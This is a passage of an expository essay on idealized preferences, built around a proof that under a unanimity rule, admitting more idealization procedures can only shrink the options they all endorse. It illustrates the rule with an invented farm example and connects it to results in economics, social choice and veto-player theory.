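# How widening the admissible set of idealizations shrinks the options that all of them endorse

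## One person, several idealizations, and the rule that all must agree

An agent that acts on someone's behalf, such as a trustee, a doctor or an AI assistant, can do what the person asks or what the person would ask for if better placed to judge. Philosophers call the move from the first to the second idealization. An *idealization procedure* is a specified way of working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as more information or longer reflection. Procedures can disagree, since what a person would want with all the relevant facts might not be what they would want after years of argument. When several procedures look defensible, a cautious agent can keep to the options that all of them favour. However, the more procedures the agent takes seriously, the fewer options are likely to qualify.

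### From requests to idealized wishes

The simplest reason to look past a request is that it can rest on a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows the diamond is in box B. If the helper hands over box A, Fred gets the box he asked for, but it is empty. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is what he picks, from his volition, which is what he would pick if he knew where the diamond was.

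The economist Bernheim would limit such corrections to judgments about means, because he holds that economic research on faulty choice has discredited only those. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it holds pears, and the red box she passed over holds apples. Norma misjudges only what the boxes contain, so an adviser who agrees with Bernheim will correct that belief and leave her preferences among fruit alone.

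Most idealizers want more than that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article on Yudkowsky's proposal, lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some gain in self-control. Its example of self-knowledge is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness. Shown a printout of their own emotions, the campaigner would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would drop the cause. The campaigner would give up an end without learning anything new about shoes, whereas Bernheim's adviser would not change a person's ends.

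Another reason is that people's judgments can change in hindsight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may regret actions that satisfied a momentary preference and may later approve of actions that felt burdensome at the time. It proposes judging a whole course of events by the person's final preferences and limiting how much retrospective dissatisfaction is tolerable.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preferences. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have, which can be circular, change with how the options are framed, or adapt to bad circumstances. Informed preferences are the ones people are able to form on accurate information and considered judgment. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends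 informed preferences and regards the ideal version as untenable, so even those who favor idealizing preferences disagree about how far to go.

It makes sense for someone who wants to see a film to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. Theorists therefore judge what an idealized person favours by asking what that person would want the actual, limited person to do. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, uses this case and traces the tradition from Sidgwick in 1874 through Rawls and Harsanyi to Railton in 1986.

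### Why no single procedure stands out

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives several reasons to doubt that all reasonable procedures lead to the same wishes. If they did, the choice among them would hardly matter.

Idealizations can differ in the order in which the person learns and experiences things. Two idealized versions of the same person may read the same books, learn the same facts and go through the same experiences in a different order, and finish with very different values. Something similar happens in ordinary life. A person falls for someone who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca, starts spending time with libertarians, and ends up with convictions that another chance meeting would not have produced. Carlsmith suggests that such effects might persist under idealization, and nobody has tested this on a fully informed person. But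 "give the person all the information" leaves the order open, so it describes a family of procedures.

The facts alone do not seem to pick out one member of the family, or some other procedure. Full information has a claim to special status because it removes mistakes about means and leaves no more facts to learn, but it does not settle conflicts between ends. On the Humean view of ends that many idealizers hold, if a person's present, partial knowledge cannot determine what they should want for its own sake, complete knowledge cannot either. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give an elegant principle against a persistent intuition that conflicts with it. In physics, one can check which weighting tends to produce true answers. In the theories that Carlsmith discusses, no such check is possible, because the procedure's output is what makes an answer about the person's values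 right.

To illustrate this, Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Does her idealized self read it? Beforehand she may call it brainwashing, and afterward she would say that it showed her a more compelling way to live, but both descriptions fit all the facts.

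Letting the person choose her own idealization procedure also has problems. People are torn about procedures too, and telling a divided person to decide by the best method is like telling a club that disagrees about voting systems to vote on them under the best system. Even a person with a settled favourite might reasonably start to doubt it on learning that it would strip away something she cherishes, and a rule that treats her preference about procedures as final leaves no room for that doubt. Appealing to what she would choose once idealized is circular. Many procedures would pass that test, including bad ones, since a process that turned her into a fanatic could easily leave her grateful for it.

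Economists have run into the same regress. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, study people whose choices conflict, such as someone who picks one thing a day ahead and another when the moment arrives. One could ask the person which choice should count, but the answer is itself a choice made under its own conditions, and giving it special authority requires a judgment that the choices do not supply. A further choice about that choice raises the same problem, and there is no natural place to stop.

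A person's outlook also changes over her life, so idealizing her at thirty and at sixty may produce two advisers who disagree, and choosing one date looks arbitrary. crazy88 and the essay's co-author report this as Sobel's 1994 "too many voices" objection. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, concludes that idealization produces too many ideal selves to give determinate advice about what a real, deliberating person ought to do. Recent writing on AI shares some of this doubt. *Positive Alignment* (2026) avoids assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and *Position* (2026) objects that such a target requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first.

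Fumagalli thinks critics overstate the ambiguity, because requirements of accuracy and consistency exclude many reconstructions of what a person wants. Even where these requirements don't single one out, they may still put bounds on the answer. This seems right as a reply to the claim that idealization gives no guidance, and Carlsmith also expects some limited consensus among a person's plausible idealized selves. But an agent that has to act still needs some way of acting on a range of answers.

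Yudkowsky names three problems that can affect an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is because it depends on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction in the wish, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's present self, and how shaky the steps that led to it are. Disagreement between procedures is a separate problem, because two procedures can give different answers even when each answer is clear, consistent and easy for the person to understand. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He is fairly relaxed about this provided that people end up somewhere nice to live, but an agent deciding whether to sell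 someone's home has less room to accept such differences.

### The unanimity rule

Some definitions make the cautious response exact. The *admissible set* is the collection of idealization procedures whose verdicts the agent allows to count. The *status quo* is what happens if the agent does nothing new. A procedure *endorses* an option if the idealized person it yields prefers that option to the status quo, where the preference concerns what should happen to the actual person. The *endorsed set* contains the options that every procedure in the admissible set endorses. If E₁ is the set of options that procedure P₁ endorses, E₂ the set that P₂ endorses, and so on up to Pₙ, then the endorsed set is

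E = E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ,

the options that appear in all of those sets. The unanimity rule tells the agent to act only on options in E. A single procedure's failure to endorse an option is a *veto*, and it is enough to remove the option. Indifference counts as failure just as much as horror does. If E turns out to be empty, the agent needs a *fallback rule* to decide what it does then.

Economists have proposed similar rules. Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, in all the choice situations that the analyst admits as relevant, the person never picks y when x is available. Where the choices conflict, the analyst leaves the two options unranked. Bernheim later gave the example of someone who will accept anything between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked. The analyst concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and no more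 than $5 to that person, and doesn't try to narrow the range. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states a numerical version. Each agent has several utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent judges one prospect at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every one of these functions, and otherwise reserves judgment.

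For idealization, each utility function becomes a *value function*, which scores how good each option is according to one idealized version of the person. The economists' rules compare any two options, but endorsement only compares each option with the status quo. An agent that finds two options in the endorsed set knows that either would improve on doing nothing, but may not know which is better.

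The rule is attractive because its result does not depend on a contested choice of procedure. Someone who trusts full information and someone who trusts long argument can both accept an action from the endorsed set, each for their own reasons, without first settling which procedure is better. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar case for their criterion, using the example of a person who chooses differently a day ahead. Some people will say that the early choice is the better guide because distance gives self-control, while others will say that one appreciates a reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone cannot resolve that disagreement, so Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices and accept the resulting ambiguity.

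The rule's neutrality has limits. An agent that follows it acts only when every admitted procedure endorses the action, but it may well do nothing when some procedure urgently favours a change, because the status quo needs no endorsement. Somebody also has to decide which procedures are admissible, so the old dispute over which procedure should rule returns as a dispute over which to admit. The new dispute is easier in one respect, because a person who cannot decide between two procedures can admit both.

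Other writers have favored similar caution without requiring unanimity. Yudkowsky, writing about the wishes of humanity as a whole, wanted an AI to be conservative about saying "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". In his scheme, distance, muddle and spread weaken the case for positive action faster than the case for a warning. The scheme also weighs the strength of wishes, so a faint objection need not block a strong and widespread wish. Arbital adds that an AI should not intervene where extrapolated wishes do not cohere. It should stop a hostile machine from destroying everyone, because people's wishes cohere on that, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

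Under strict unanimity, adding a procedure to the admissible set can rule out more actions but can never restore one that another procedure has rejected. Being more permissive about procedures can therefore leave fewer permissible actions. Because "permissive" and "strict" could describe either the procedures or the actions, it is safer to talk about width. An admissible set is *wide* if it includes many different procedures and *narrow* if it includes few. Bernheim and Rangel saw the danger of width in their own setting, where inconsistencies across every conceivable choice situation might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

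### Mara's farm

An invented example makes the rule easier to follow. Mara owns a farm, and an assistant acts for her. It is considering six options:

- (a) pay an overdue tax bill
- (b) insulate the house
- (c) give a tenth of the land to a nature reserve
- (d) end livestock farming
- (e) sell up and donate the proceeds
- (f) convert the barns to holiday lets

In the status quo the bill stays unpaid, the house stays cold, and Mara keeps her land, her animals and her barns as they are. The assistant compares each option with the status quo separately, so it does not need to check whether the options are compatible with each other. Options (e) and (f) plainly are not.

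Six idealization procedures are on the table, and they endorse the following.

| Procedure | a: tax bill | b: insulation | c: reserve | d: end livestock | e: sell and donate | f: holiday lets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: full information | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| P2: information plus vivid acquaintance with all affected | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| P3: long argument with others | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
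| P4: reflection that stays close to her present commitments | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| P5: great cognitive enhancement | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| P6: enhancement without limit | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |

The verdicts are made up, but the procedures resemble ones that philosophers take seriously. P2 adds vivid imagination to the information in P1. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a man who knows that $10,000 would save several lives in expectation and is about to spend it on a grand piano, but would give it away if he pictured those lives vividly enough. In Mara's case, those affected include the animals, and P2 endorses option (d), which P1 did not. P4 is similar to an adviser Carlsmith sometimes imagines, a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere and watch anything but is not much cleverer than he is, which makes him trust it more.

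P6, at the other end, is an idealized self that Carlsmith pictures with a brain the size of a galaxy. His perfect world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirrors, and he cannot explain its appeal to the man he came from, which in Yudkowsky's terms is a long distance. The facts don't settle whether such a being has seen something important or has simply become a stranger, so an assistant unwilling to take sides might admit P6 along with the rest.

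If the assistant admits only P1, it may act on four of the six options. If it admits all six procedures, it may act on none, even though at least two procedures endorse each option. Five endorse paying the tax bill, but the assistant may not pay it because P6 does not.

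## Why an added idealization can only remove endorsed options

Once P6 has removed the tax bill from Mara's list, no further procedure can bring it back, because the unanimity rule keeps an option only if every procedure endorses it. This would be true even if the made-up verdicts were different.

Let A and B be two admissible sets, and suppose that every procedure in A is also in B. Write E(A) and E(B) for their endorsed sets. Take any option x in E(B). Every procedure in B endorses x. The procedures in A all belong to B, so they endorse x as well, which means that x is in E(A). Since x could have been any member of E(B),

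if A ⊆ B, then E(B) ⊆ E(A).

The proof assumes only that each procedure has a fixed list of options it endorses, and that this list stays the same whichever other procedures the agent admits. The idealized people need not have consistent preferences, or preferences that fit on a numerical scale. E(B) and E(A) can be equal, so adding a procedure may remove no options. If the agent admits no procedures, nothing can veto an option, so every option counts as endorsed by default and the rule gives no protection.

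### Mara's list in three orders

A new procedure removes exactly the listed options that it does not endorse, so its effect depends on which options are still on the list when it is admitted. Here is what remains of Mara's six options as the assistant admits the same six procedures in three different orders.

| Procedures admitted so far | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P6 | P3, P2, P1, P4, P5, P6 | P6, P5, P4, P3, P2, P1 |
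|---|---|---|---|
| one | a, b, c, f | a, b, c, d, e | d, e |
| two | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | d, e |
| three | a, b, c | a, b, c | none |
| four | a, b | a, b | none |
| five | a | a | none |
| six | none | none | none |

When the procedures are added in numbered order, the number of options they all endorse goes from four to three, three, two, one and none. P3, the procedure of long argument with others, removes nothing when it enters, because only the tax bill, the insulation and the reserve are left and it endorses all three. If P3 enters first, it keeps the holiday lets off the list, and P1 then removes the option of ending livestock farming, which never got onto the list in the numbered order. So the number of options P3 removes from Mara's list depends on which procedures are already in.

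All 720 possible orders of adding the procedures end with an empty list, because an intersection doesn't depend on the order in which it is taken. The orders differ in how soon the assistant runs out of options. Starting from full information, it keeps at least one option until the sixth procedure is added, but starting from unlimited enhancement, it has none left once the third is added.

The summary "more procedures, fewer options" is true only when the larger set of procedures contains the smaller one. For example, P2 and P3 together leave four options, while P6 alone leaves two. If an assistant swaps one procedure for another, or compares two sets that only partly overlap, the proof does not establish which list of options will be longer.

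### How strong an endorsement has to be

An agent could use a stricter standard than preference over the status quo and count only the options that the idealized person ranks best. It could also use a looser standard and count every option that the idealized person finds no worse than the status quo. Under either standard, each procedure has a fixed list of endorsed options, so the same proof applies and adding a procedure can only remove options from the set that all of them endorse.

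How quickly the options run out can depend heavily on what counts as endorsement, though. Suppose that P1 ranks the insulation highest, P2 ranks ending livestock farming highest, P4 ranks paying the tax bill highest, and P3, P5 and P6 all rank Mara selling up and donating the proceeds highest. If the assistant requires an option to be best of all, it has one option under P1 and none once P2 is added. But suppose it requires only that an option be no worse than the status quo, and P6 is indifferent to the tax bill, as a being with a galaxy-sized brain might well be. Then all six procedures endorse paying the bill.

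Doing nothing always passes this weakest test, because the status quo is no worse than itself. An agent that uses the test will therefore always have the status quo on its list, but may have nothing else.

The choice of standard matters most when an idealized person is indifferent. Suppose a procedure puts Mara through decades of contemplation and leaves her so serene that she does not mind what happens to the farm. She vetoes every option if endorsing one means preferring it to the status quo, but none if it means finding the option no worse. It seems odd that someone who minds nothing could paralyse the assistant, which is a reason to prefer the second, weaker standard. But that standard also lets the assistant do things that no idealized Mara wants, which is worrying when an agent has a lot of power.

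### What grows instead

Some sets of options grow as the admissible set widens, such as the set of options that at least one procedure ranks first. If a procedure in A ranks x first, that procedure is also in B, so x stays in the set when A grows into B. With the favourites above, this set starts with the insulation, gains the end of livestock farming with P2, the sale with P3 and the tax bill with P4, and then stays at four options. Over the same six steps, the endorsed set falls from four options to none.

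The same is true of undominated options. An option is *undominated* if no other available option is ranked above it by every admissible procedure. Adding a procedure gives rivals another ranking in which they must beat the option, so an undominated option stays undominated. It need not be ranked first by any procedure. If P1 ranks the insulation above the reserve and the reserve above ending livestock farming, and P2 reverses that ranking, the reserve is second in both but undominated, because neither of the other two options beats it in both.

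Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, find both movements in a simple model of investment. Their investor starts with equal amounts of two securities. One pays a dollar in state 1 and the other pays a dollar in state 2, so the starting position pays the same in both states. The investor dislikes risk but is unsure how strongly, and is unsure how likely state 1 is. Each combination of a probability and an attitude to risk picks out a best portfolio. If the two securities cost the same, an investor who is certain that the states are equally likely will keep equal amounts, whereas one who admits any probability from 40% to 60% has reason to hold more of either.

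Karni and Vierø prove that when an investor's beliefs and risk attitudes are more incomplete, the set of portfolios the investor might choose can gain members but never loses any. They call this unpredictability, since an observer cannot tell which one the investor will pick. Inertia also increases, because the investor trades only if the trade looks better than the current holdings under every probability and risk attitude the investor admits.

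One can also shrink the set instead of widening it. In *Ordinal regression revisited* (2008), Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński describe a method for helping people rank alternatives. The person compares a few alternatives they know well, and the analyst keeps every value function of a certain form that fits the answers. The analyst then works out two rankings. In the "necessary" ranking, one alternative is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every remaining value function. In the "possible" ranking, it only has to do so on one. A new answer can only rule out value functions, so the necessary ranking gains comparisons, the possible ranking loses them, and the two converge.

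An agent that serves idealized values can therefore regain options when evidence counts against a procedure, but not when evidence supports adding another. The method's counterpart to the agent with no procedures is the case where no value function of the required form fits the person's answers. Greco and colleagues note that the two rankings are then no longer meaningful.

### Earlier forms of the rule

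Economists worked out this structure for disagreements between people and for uncertainty about facts well before anyone applied it to idealizations. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that writers on social welfare had concentrated on two extremes, in which different people's welfare can be compared either fully or not at all. He pointed out that people often make judgments that fit neither extreme, and he developed a continuum of assumptions in between.

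As Pivato (2010) describes it in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the construction adds up people's welfare using weights that can vary within a certain range. One outcome ranks above another only if it has a higher total under every weighting in the range. Sen asked, for example, whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. One can answer no without knowing exactly how to convert Nero's welfare into theirs.

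Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, retell a two-person case from Sen in which state X is much better than state Y for one person and slightly worse for the other. Suppose the first person gains 10 units of welfare from X and the second loses 2. If each unit of the second's welfare counts w times as much as a unit of the first's, the advantage of X is 10 − 2w, which is positive when w is below 5.

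A planner who admits weights from 1/4 to 4 will judge X better. If the planner widens the range to 1/10 to 10, it includes weights above 5, which favour Y, so the planner can no longer rank the two states. A planner who admits a single weight can rank every pair of states, but once every positive weight is admitted, the only rankings left are those on which the two people agree. Each weight corresponds to an idealization procedure, and the range of weights corresponds to the admissible set.

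Being unranked is different from being equally good. If X and Y were equally good, any improvement to X would make it better than Y. But if the first person's gain rises from 10 to 11, the advantage of X at a weight of 10 is 11 − 20, which is still negative, so X and Y remain unranked. Piggins and Salles attribute the general point to the philosopher Broome. For Mara's assistant, this means a veto removes an option from the list without showing that the option is worse than the status quo or equally good.

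Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply this approach to disagreements about how much weight to give to inequality. They derive a rule that uses a set of evaluation functions, each with its own degree of aversion to inequality, and they have problems such as global environmental policy and pandemics in mind. Sen's weights are easier to widen than a set of idealization procedures. In the two-person case the weights lie on a line, so one can extend the range a little at each end and know that the new range contains the old. Full information, long argument and cognitive enhancement don't fall along any obvious line, so an agent has to construct the order in which to add them.

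Bewley applied the unanimity idea to beliefs. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe the model. A person has one utility function but several probability distributions in mind, and judges one prospect at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high on every distribution. Take a bet that pays $100 if it rains and costs $50 if it does not, and suppose that the person values money in proportion to its amount. If the admissible probabilities of rain run from 40% to 60%, the bet is worth at least $10 on all of them. If they run from 30% to 70%, the bet loses $5 on average at the low end, and the person can no longer say that it beats not betting. (Bewley's assumption that people then stay with the status quo is a separate matter, about how to act when a ranking runs out.)

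*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) describes Bewley's 1986 paper as perhaps the earliest explicit example in decision theory of ranking by a family of functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already imagined something similar but did not develop it.

Nakamura and Yanagita compare Bewley's model with its opposite, which Lehrer and Teper studied in 2011. In Lehrer and Teper's model, one prospect is at least as good as another if at least one distribution supports that verdict. This rule can compare any two prospects, but its verdicts can be inconsistent with one another.

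Suppose that Mara can carry out only one of three plans. Her procedure P1 ranks the insulation above the holiday lets and the lets above selling up, while P3 ranks selling up above the insulation and the insulation above the lets. An assistant that switches whenever one procedure ranks the new plan higher could switch from the insulation to selling up, following P3, and then from selling up to the lets, following P1. It would finish with a plan that both procedures rank below the one it started with. Bewley's rule avoids this but leaves some pairs unranked.

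Sen and Bewley both start with a set of weights or probabilities and obtain a ranking with gaps. Shapley and Baucells in 1998, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, showed that one can also go in the other direction. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state the theorem in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. Suppose that a person ranks lotteries over a finite number of outcomes but may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose also that the ranking meets these conditions:

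- every lottery is at least as good as itself
- if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r
- mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare
- a comparison that holds all along a converging series of lotteries also holds at its limit

Then there is a set U of utility functions such that p is at least as good as q exactly when

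∑ p(x)u(x) ≥ ∑ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome x. The converse also holds, since any such set produces a ranking that meets the conditions. A single function is enough if and only if the ranking has no gaps.

This makes the unanimity rule's caution seem less arbitrary. An agent that accepts gaps in its ranking but wants its comparisons to meet these conditions already ranks lotteries as though it were applying unanimity to some set of value functions. The theorem doesn't show whether those functions are credible idealizations of anybody, so the agent has to settle that on other grounds.

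### Additions that change nothing

Adding P3 third removed nothing from Mara's list. An addition can be harmless in a more general way, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the value functions from P1 and P2 score three of Mara's options as follows, with the status quo at zero.

| Value function | insulation | reserve | end livestock |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +6 | +2 | −3 |
| P2 | +1 | +4 | +5 |
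| half of P1 plus half of P2 | +3.5 | +3 | +1 |
| P1 minus P2 | +5 | −2 | −8 |

P1 and P2 both endorse the insulation and the reserve. The half-and-half function endorses those two as well, so adding it removes nothing. This is bound to happen. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the value functions already present, and let the new one be

v = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where no weight θ is negative, at least one is positive, and γ is any constant. For an option x and the status quo s, the constant cancels, and v(x) − v(s) is the weighted sum of the differences u₁(x) − u₁(s), …, uₙ(x) − uₙ(s). If every existing function prefers x to s, all those differences are positive, and so is their weighted sum. The new function therefore endorses everything that was in the endorsed set.

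This works without deciding how P1's units compare with P2's. Multiplying all of P2's scores by a hundred changes the mixed scores a great deal, but the weighted sum of two positive numbers is still positive. The requirement that at least one weight be positive rules out the serene Mara. Her value function is constant, so she would veto every option if endorsement meant strict preference.

The last row of the table has a negative weight. It describes someone who shares P1's values but counts whatever P2 values as a loss. That person rejects the reserve, so the reserve can't be among the options that every idealization endorses if this one is admitted.

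Harsanyi proved in 1955 that weighted sums are the only safe additions when the options include all lotteries. His theorem is about individuals and the society they form, but it applies here if the existing procedures are treated as the individuals and the added procedure as society. In the version that Danan and colleagues give, two conditions are equivalent: the added procedure ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever all the existing procedures do, and its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights, plus a constant. On a short menu like Mara's, an added procedure can fail the weighted-sum condition and still be safe, because six options allow few comparisons on which it could differ from the others.

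The variety of the procedures therefore matters more than their number. An assistant could add a thousand blends of P1 and P2 without losing an option, but adding just the function in the last row removes the reserve. Karni and Vierø also use the fact that blends remove no options when they assume, without loss of generality, that their set of utility functions already contains every mixture of its members. For the same reason, an assistant checking a large admissible set can skip any function it knows to be a blend of others.

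A blend of idealizations is redundant only if its scores are a weighted sum of the others' scores. A procedure can be intermediate in method without being intermediate in values. For example, someone who has read half of a library may have picked up a conviction held neither by someone who has read none of it nor by someone who has read it all. The order of reading can also affect where a person ends up, as Carlsmith's example of the move to Delaware suggests.

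Harsanyi's condition limits which utility functions an agent can add without breaking an agreement, but puts no comparable limit on which it may drop. In the theorem of Danan and colleagues, society may rank everything by one utility function even if every individual has many and leaves many pairs unranked. To prevent this, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* proposes the further principle that if no individual considers one prospect at least as good as another, society must not consider it so either. Given some minimal agreement among the individuals, this means that for every way of choosing one utility function from each individual, society must keep some weighted sum of the chosen functions. An assistant removing functions from its admissible set could apply the same test. Dropping a function that is a blend of the rest loses nothing, but dropping one that is not may create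 a false appearance of agreement.

Political scientists have a similar result about vetoes in government. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. Suppose policies lie on a line, the status quo is at 9, and two veto players have ideals at 2 and 6. The player at 2 accepts anything between −5 and 9, and the player at 6 accepts anything between 3 and 9, so only policies between 3 and 9 can replace the status quo.

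A third player whose ideal is at 4 would accept everything between −1 and 9, and so would block nothing that the other two allow. Tsebelis says that the existing players "absorb" this one. A third player at 8 would instead cut the range to the policies between 7 and 9, and one at 10 would leave no acceptable change.

Tsebelis proves the absorption rule for any number of dimensions. Suppose all the existing players prefer policy X to the status quo and a newcomer does not. A line (or, in more dimensions, a plane) cuts the segment between X and the status quo in half at a right angle. The existing players' ideals are all on X's side of it, since they are closer to X, and the newcomer's ideal is not. The newcomer's ideal must therefore be outside the area that the existing players' ideals enclose, so a newcomer whose ideal is inside that area never adds a veto.

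This is the weighted-sum rule in geometric form. The negative of the squared distance from a player's ideal policy can represent a preference for closer policies. Averaging these functions for the players at 2 and 6 gives −½(x − 2)² − ½(x − 6)² = −(x − 4)² − 4, which is the function for a player at 4, plus a constant.

Tsebelis applies the rule to France, where government ordinances needed the president's signature. A president from the same majority as parliament adds no obstacle, because the majority absorbs that veto. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances, the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. The office had the same formal power in both situations, but its effect depended on how far the president's position was from those of the other players, just as P3's effect on Mara's list depends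 on which procedures it joins.

### Where the result stops holding

The proof holds only if nothing but the admissible set of idealizations changes. In practice, other things may change at the same time, and then new options can join those that every idealization endorses.

A more intelligent or better informed idealized person might think of a plan that nobody had considered, such as leasing the barns to a neighbour who will pay the tax bill. If every procedure endorses the plan, the list of endorsed options grows. This growth comes from the added option, not from the new procedure's verdicts, because the old, narrower set of procedures would also have endorsed the plan if anyone had proposed it.

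The status quo may also change, especially if the agent deliberates for a long time. While the assistant considers more procedures, Mara's unpaid bill accrues penalties, which makes doing nothing worse. In Tsebelis's model, veto players at 2, 6 and 10 cannot agree on any change when the status quo is at 9. If the status quo moves to 12, all three prefer any policy between 8 and 12. An agent that notices its list of endorsed options growing as it deliberates should check whether it has found new agreement or has only let the status quo get worse.

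Changing the meaning of endorsement from "better than the status quo" to "no worse than the status quo" can also restore options, as it did for the tax bill. Giving up unanimity can restore them too. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, where governments in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

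Under majority voting, admitting another procedure can either add or remove endorsed options. Suppose Mara's assistant admits procedures in numbered order and acts on whatever more than half of those admitted so far endorse. Ending livestock farming lacks a majority under P1 alone and still lacks one after P2 is added. It gains a majority with P3, loses it with P4 and regains it with P5.

Even a rule that seems close to unanimity can behave this way. Suppose an option counts as endorsed if no procedure ranks it below the status quo and at least one ranks it above. Strict preference takes this form in the model of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that one lottery can be strictly better than another overall in that model even though some of the utility functions assign them the same expected utility.

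Now suppose the assistant is considering free rubber mats for the cowshed. P1, with full information, yields no preference about the mats, so they are not endorsed under P1 alone. P2, which involves vivid acquaintance with the cows, yields a preference for them, so adding P2 puts them on the list. Adding procedures can still only make it harder to meet the requirement that none yields an objection, but it makes it easier to meet the requirement that at least one yields support. Once one procedure supports an option, further procedures can only remove it.

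Finally, the procedures may influence one another. The proof assumes that each procedure's list stays the same whichever other procedures are in the set. But P3 consists of long argument with others, and if those others include the idealized Mara that P2 yields, admitting P2 could change what P3 endorses. For example, P3 might endorse the holiday lets after further argument, having opposed them before. The assistant would then be dealing with a different procedure that is still called P3.

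## How fast the endorsed set shrinks

The proof shows that adding a procedure can only remove options, but it does not show how quickly the set shrinks. Mara's list went from four options to none over six procedures, but her table is invented, and a different one could have emptied the list at the second procedure or not at all. Finding a general rate requires assumptions about how the procedures' verdicts relate to one another. The assumptions below are models simple enough to solve, and none rests on measurements of anyone's idealized selves. With 100 options and ten procedures, they can leave dozens of options or practically none.

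### Unrelated verdicts

Suppose that each procedure endorses half of all options, and that its verdict on an option is independent of the other procedures' verdicts, as if a separate coin toss settled each one. The chance that k procedures all endorse a given option is then

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᵏ.

Of 100 options, an average of about 3 survive five procedures and 0.1 survive ten. If the options also survive independently of one another, then after ten procedures none is left about 91% of the time, and usually only one is left otherwise. Searching for more options is a slow way to offset this, because each extra procedure doubles the number needed to expect one survivor. That number is 1,024 for ten procedures and about a million for twenty.

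The average number of surviving options stays the same even when the verdicts on different options are linked, but the chance that none survive changes. Suppose all 100 options are ways of expanding the farm, and each procedure accepts or rejects all of them depending on whether it endorses Mara farming at all. The average after ten procedures is still 0.1, but now there is a 1-in-1,024 chance that all 100 options survive, and otherwise none do. Yudkowsky describes a similar link when he points out that doubt about what kind of person to become may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions.

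A higher rate of endorsement slows the decline, but the decline is still exponential. If each procedure endorses 90% of options, then on average about 35 of 100 survive ten procedures, 12 survive twenty and 0.5 survive fifty.

Agreement disappears much faster if an option has to be ranked first by every procedure. Suppose that k procedures rank n options independently, with every ranking equally likely. Each of the other k − 1 procedures has a 1/n chance of ranking the same option first as the first procedure does, so all k agree with probability n¹⁻ᵏ. For 100 options, that is 1 in 100 with two procedures and 1 in 10,000 with three.

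### Verdicts with a shared part

Mara's first four procedures endorse four, four, five and three of her six options. If their verdicts were unrelated, all four would endorse the same option in 1.1 cases on average, but they jointly endorse two, the tax bill and the insulation. We would expect some surplus because all four idealizations start with Mara.

A common way to model this is to look at the gain that each procedure finds in an option, compared with the status quo, and to split it into a part common to all procedures and a part of its own:

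Gᵢ = √r Z + √(1 − r) εᵢ.

Here Z is the shared part and εᵢ is the private part for procedure i, all drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Procedure i endorses the option if Gᵢ is positive. The square roots make r the correlation between any two procedures' gains. When r = 0, the endorsements are independent coin tosses, as before, and when r = 1, every procedure has the same gain.

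At r = ½ the answer is very simple. The two parts then have equal weight, so procedure i endorses the option exactly when Z + εᵢ > 0, or in other words when Z > −εᵢ. All k procedures endorse it when Z is larger than every one of −ε₁, …, −εₖ. Because the bell curve is symmetric, those k numbers and Z are k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and each of them is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that all k procedures endorse the option is therefore exactly

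1/(k + 1).

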